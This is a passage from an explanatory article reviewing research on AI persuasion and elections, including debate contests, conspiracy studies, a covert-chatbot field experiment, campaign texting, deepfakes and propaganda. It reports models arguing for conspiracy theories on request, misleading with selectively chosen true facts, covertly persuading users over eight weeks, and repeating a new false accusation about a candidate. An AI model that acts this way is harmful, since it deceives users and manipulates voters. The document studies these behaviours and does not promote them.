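In his newsletter *Import AI 462* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the study under the heading "Superpersuasion" and wrote that AI can "decisively out-persuade humans". There is a good case for this, since the experts had money, practice and their choice of topics, and still lost. People who use AI to win votes or donations have no reason to slow it to human typing speed, so an advantage that depends on speed still counts.

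The case against is that AI did no better than the coached debaters when it had the same number of words and the same time. The results show no sign that AI finds arguments nobody else would think of, or reads people so well that a few sentences are enough to persuade them. The rules may also have slowed the humans unnecessarily. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign that employed people to do this work would give them prepared answers to paste in. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but did not test such a team.

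If superhuman persuasion means persuading people better than humans can, AI achieved it in this setting against these experts. Whether AI can become much more persuasive depends partly on how it did so. A more intelligent model could keep finding better arguments, but people can read only so many facts in 14 minutes.

### Do the facts need to be true?

In the 2026 contests, the total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

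Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of their four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about the same. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. The study had no control group, but earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change among people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

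When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11.0. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. It could still mislead with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context. This kind of deception is harder to police because checking the claims one by one will reveal few errors.

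Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theory when the researchers asked them to, and each raised belief in it by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the same request, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether a capable model is an effective liar therefore depends on choices its developer makes.

True claims had some advantages over false ones. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims reduced belief to below its starting level. When participants wrote mock social media posts, arguing against conspiracies had changed what they were willing to share far more than arguing for them had. People may be more careful about what they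 say in public than about what they privately believe, although these posts were hypothetical.

People may not notice that an AI is unreliable unless they learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants five conversations with an adviser about reasoning questions. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust a reliable AI much more than one that was always wrong. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. In a further experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. The quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues did become warier, but mainly after an AI had argued against an answer they were already sure of, a warning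 people don't get when they have no idea of the answer.

### What lasts, and what the contests left out

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated their attitudes a second time, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, its participants received a new £1 bonus, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

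A lasting 2-point shift from one 14-minute chat is still notable, and because it lasted, participants probably weren't just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But most of AI's advantage had disappeared. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but nobody has yet tested that with these methods.

The participants were also paid volunteers talking with strangers, and a friend or family doctor may have more influence than any amount of information. The conversations were all in text, so the canvassers could not use their voices or faces. The stakes were low, because giving away part of an unexpected pound is very different from setting up a monthly donation or changing a vote. The researchers did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

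AI also did better than advertising, the main way campaigns persuade people. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared four models with a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a human advocate argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the models raised it by 20.3 on average, and even the weakest model beat the video. On the second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead used an advert's result from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. The adjusted effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models.

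These comparisons were unequal because a typical chat ran to seven turns and about 600 words from the AI. They can't show whether the AI argued better than the person in the video or just had more time and a chance to respond. They also leave out the main advantage of an advert, which is that it can reach people who wouldn't choose to spend several minutes discussing tuition fees with a chatbot.

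## Has AI persuasion changed elections?

There is no good evidence so far that AI persuasion has decided an election, but there is also little evidence that it couldn't, because researchers have mostly measured attitudes and voting intentions rather than votes. People often conflate using AI to make fake videos and mass-produced news stories and posts with using it to persuade people in conversation, where AI beat the experts in 2026. The two uses need separate evidence because a fake video can do damage even if AI argues badly.

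### The warnings about 2024

The 2024 US presidential election "was supposed to be the 'first AI election'", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Experts had warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes (realistic faked images, audio or video) and fabricated evidence of fraud. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a review published in September 2024, also raised the concern that language models would mass-produce messages tailored to each voter with hardly any human work. But the measured effects were modest. In one experiment cited in the review, messages written by GPT-3 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2–4%.

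Campaigns used AI that year, often to produce material faster. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes a politician in Georgia who used it for blog posts, images and podcasts, and candidates in the presidential primaries who offered voters chatbots of themselves. But researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found only about $50,000 worth of AI-generated adverts in the 2024 cycle. Foreign propagandists also used AI, without much success. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, which Tadepalli cites, covered five. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads, and many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

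This evidence suggests that if AI had little influence in 2024, it may have been because few people used it well or saw what it produced, regardless of what the models could do. None of the evidence measures an effect on votes.

### Conversations with voters

Lin and colleagues tested how persuasive the models could be during the same campaign. In their study, which *Nature* published in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants first explained their preferences in writing and then talked with the AI for about six minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* They knew it would try to persuade them. The researchers told the model to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to what the participant had said. They ran similar experiments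 before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

The conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by around 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale, according to a commentary on the study (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). People who opposed the candidate moved most. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved a little over 2 points towards Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and they reached double digits in Massachusetts. A likely explanation is that most Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and Harris, and much less about psychedelics.

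AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The average advert therefore had an effect of about 1 point, and the pro-Trump chatbot's effect was only about twice that. About a third of the effect remained a month later. In their *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a similar share, 36–42%, remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o.

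The Spokesman-Review reports that about 1 in 25 participants in the US, and 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland, went from not supporting the AI's candidate to supporting them. These were survey answers, so they can't show how many votes a real campaign would gain.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. This preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever an economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

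Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. With a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the bus example, those shifts would be about 1 and 9 points on a 0–100 scale. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The 9-point shift is close to what earlier survey experiments found, so Kalla's participants don't seem to have been unusually stubborn.

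The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison like the one in the bus example would give a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. Even 0.12 is only a third of the overt effect.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. This is convincing for ordinary chatbot use, but it is less clear why the covert chatbot did so badly. Its arguments may have been weak, or it may have had few chances to make them, since the average includes people who may hardly ever have mentioned economic policy. A developer willing to steer conversations towards politics would have more chances, though users might notice.

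### How many minds could a campaign change?

The total influence of a persuader depends on how many people it contacts, what share of them engage, how far a conversation moves them and how much of that lasts:

$$\text{minds changed} = \text{people contacted} \times \text{share who engage} \times \text{effect} \times \text{share that lasts}$$

Survey experiments measure the third term, and sometimes the fourth, but take the first two for granted. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) makes the related criticism that most studies force participants to see the AI's messages and never ask whether participants consider such outreach legitimate.

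In the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that campaigns load with approved material and that can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one, though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the texting business expected AI texting to be revolutionary, while others thought political texts were annoying and that AI wouldn't improve them.

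Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. If a campaign texted 100,000 voters and got the same response rate, 1,700 people would reply. If each had a conversation as effective as Kalla's overt one, the campaign would change 1,700 × 0.21 = 357 minds. The table also includes a smaller assumed effect, and shows how many minds would still be changed after a month if a third of the effect lasted that long.

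| Assumed effect on those who reply | Minds changed at first | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| 21 percentage points, as in Kalla's overt conversation | 357 | 119 |
| 1 person in 25, as in the US presidential experiment | 68 | 23 |

These numbers are illustrative, and even the lower row is probably an overestimate, because it applies a survey result to a campaign. Survey participants have agreed to a conversation, while someone who replies to a campaign text may just be asking the campaign to stop texting. In the campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, and some of those who stayed probably supported the candidate already.

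An advert that reached 70,000 of the same voters and persuaded one in 200 would change 350 minds, about as many as the table's most generous figure. A weak message can therefore change as many minds as a strong one if far more people see it.

The difficulty of reaching voters also limits how much money AI saves. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a chatbot costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. These estimates account for both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. AI-written text costs almost nothing, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

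### Did the midterms show that AI doesn't persuade?

AI-made adverts were far more common in 2026 than texting chatbots. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220, worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Tadepalli gives a later figure of at least $187 million. One advert showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton.

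Tadepalli uses these adverts to argue that the election results show no sign of AI persuasion. Republicans paid for about 90% of them, so if AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli adds that the campaigns admitted the adverts weren't very effective.

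The argument counts against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Polls go wrong for many reasons, such as reaching the wrong people or misjudging who will vote. If AI had gained Republicans half a point and other polling errors had favoured them by four and a half, the polls would still have underestimated Democrats by four points. The polls would also already reflect the views of anyone the adverts had persuaded before a pollster called.

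Spending on adverts is also a poor measure of what AI does best, because an AI-made advert is still a short message that the viewer can't answer. AI makes adverts cheaper to produce and can put a candidate in scenes that never happened, but none of the experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders tested anything like these adverts. The spending also doesn't show which party had more AI conversations with voters, and Parsi, who used the chatbots, is a Democrat.

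A campaign could run a much better test by randomly choosing which voters its chatbot texts, then surveying both groups after the election. Until someone does this, Bode and Groome (2026) seem right that "fundamental questions remain" about AI's reliability and effectiveness. They wrote this in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, a report on a meeting of researchers that New York University and the Knight-Georgetown Institute held days before the midterms.

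### Fakes and propaganda

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared on X, falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz in 2024. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it.

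Those users chose to ask a chatbot a question, and it gave them the false claim as an answer. The chatbots probably repeated the claim because it was new. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that popular chatbots consistently pushed back when the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested them on familiar falsehoods such as rigged voting machines. Chatbots can draw on plenty of online rebuttals to familiar lies, but there may be none yet for a lie that is one day old. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at the chatbots, and the number of views does not show how many people believed the video or changed their vote.

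Other operations have also been more successful than the five in OpenAI's first report. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, and legitimate outlets published some of them.

Such campaigns may not be trying to change beliefs. Researchers at Clemson University tracked 11 of Storm-1516's false stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, including one about a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. In the week after it appeared, each story accounted for an average of about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, said in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) that the aim was to change what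 people talk about, which can also mislead politicians about what the public thinks. The study measured attention and did not isolate AI's contribution. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

### Why the experiments and the world differ

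Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks persuasiveness is the "easy" part. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that it is hard to get someone's attention and harder to shift a view they already hold. The evidence for the first claim is strong, since the difficulty of getting attention explains both the 1.7% response rate and the gap between Kalla's two results. The second claim is less certain. Lin and colleagues found small effects on views of Trump and Harris, as Simon would expect, but people who opposed a candidate moved more than that candidate's supporters did.

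Tadepalli makes a similar point about attention and calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants treat the AI as a trusted source by default, while a canvasser first has to stop people from closing the door.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of the median person and that of the median professional. This doesn't contradict the 2026 contests, because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and shaping the views of whole populations. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, but is moderately uncertain.

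But a lack of visible effects is weak evidence about how persuasive AI can be when few people are using it to persuade. Campaigns were only experimenting with chatbots in 2026, and they have reason to be careful. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that a chatbot may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Linch also accepts that experiments may underestimate AI's persuasiveness because researchers rarely let it lie. On this view, the false identities in the secret Reddit experiment were unethical but made the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI to do harm will also let it lie.

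### When small effects could matter

Vargiu and Nai note that even the shifts of less than 1 point that adverts produce can matter a great deal in close races. By the generous calculation above, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters might win a race it would otherwise have lost by 100 votes. But the opposing campaign can buy the same chatbot, which would cancel out much of the advantage.

A company that controls a popular chatbot has no such problem reaching voters, because they start the conversation themselves. In a survey cited by Xinhua, one in five US voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Some political groups now advise candidates on how to shape what chatbots say about them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that a chatbot's political bias can affect its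 answers in ways users don't notice. It also cites research in which people resisted opposing views less when the source was a chatbot rather than a human, because they saw the chatbot as less biased.

Kalla's result gives a rough idea of the scale. If 10 million voters used a chatbot that covertly argued for one side of an issue, a shift of 1 percentage point would change 100,000 minds, hundreds of times more than the texting campaign did. The true effect could be zero, and an opinion on one economic policy often won't decide a vote. The effect could also be larger if people used the chatbot for years, or if it slanted its answers on many issues at once, which Kalla did not test. Polls can miss by four points, so a 1-point shift would be nearly impossible to spot in an election result, and anyone looking for it would have to test the chatbot's answers directly.
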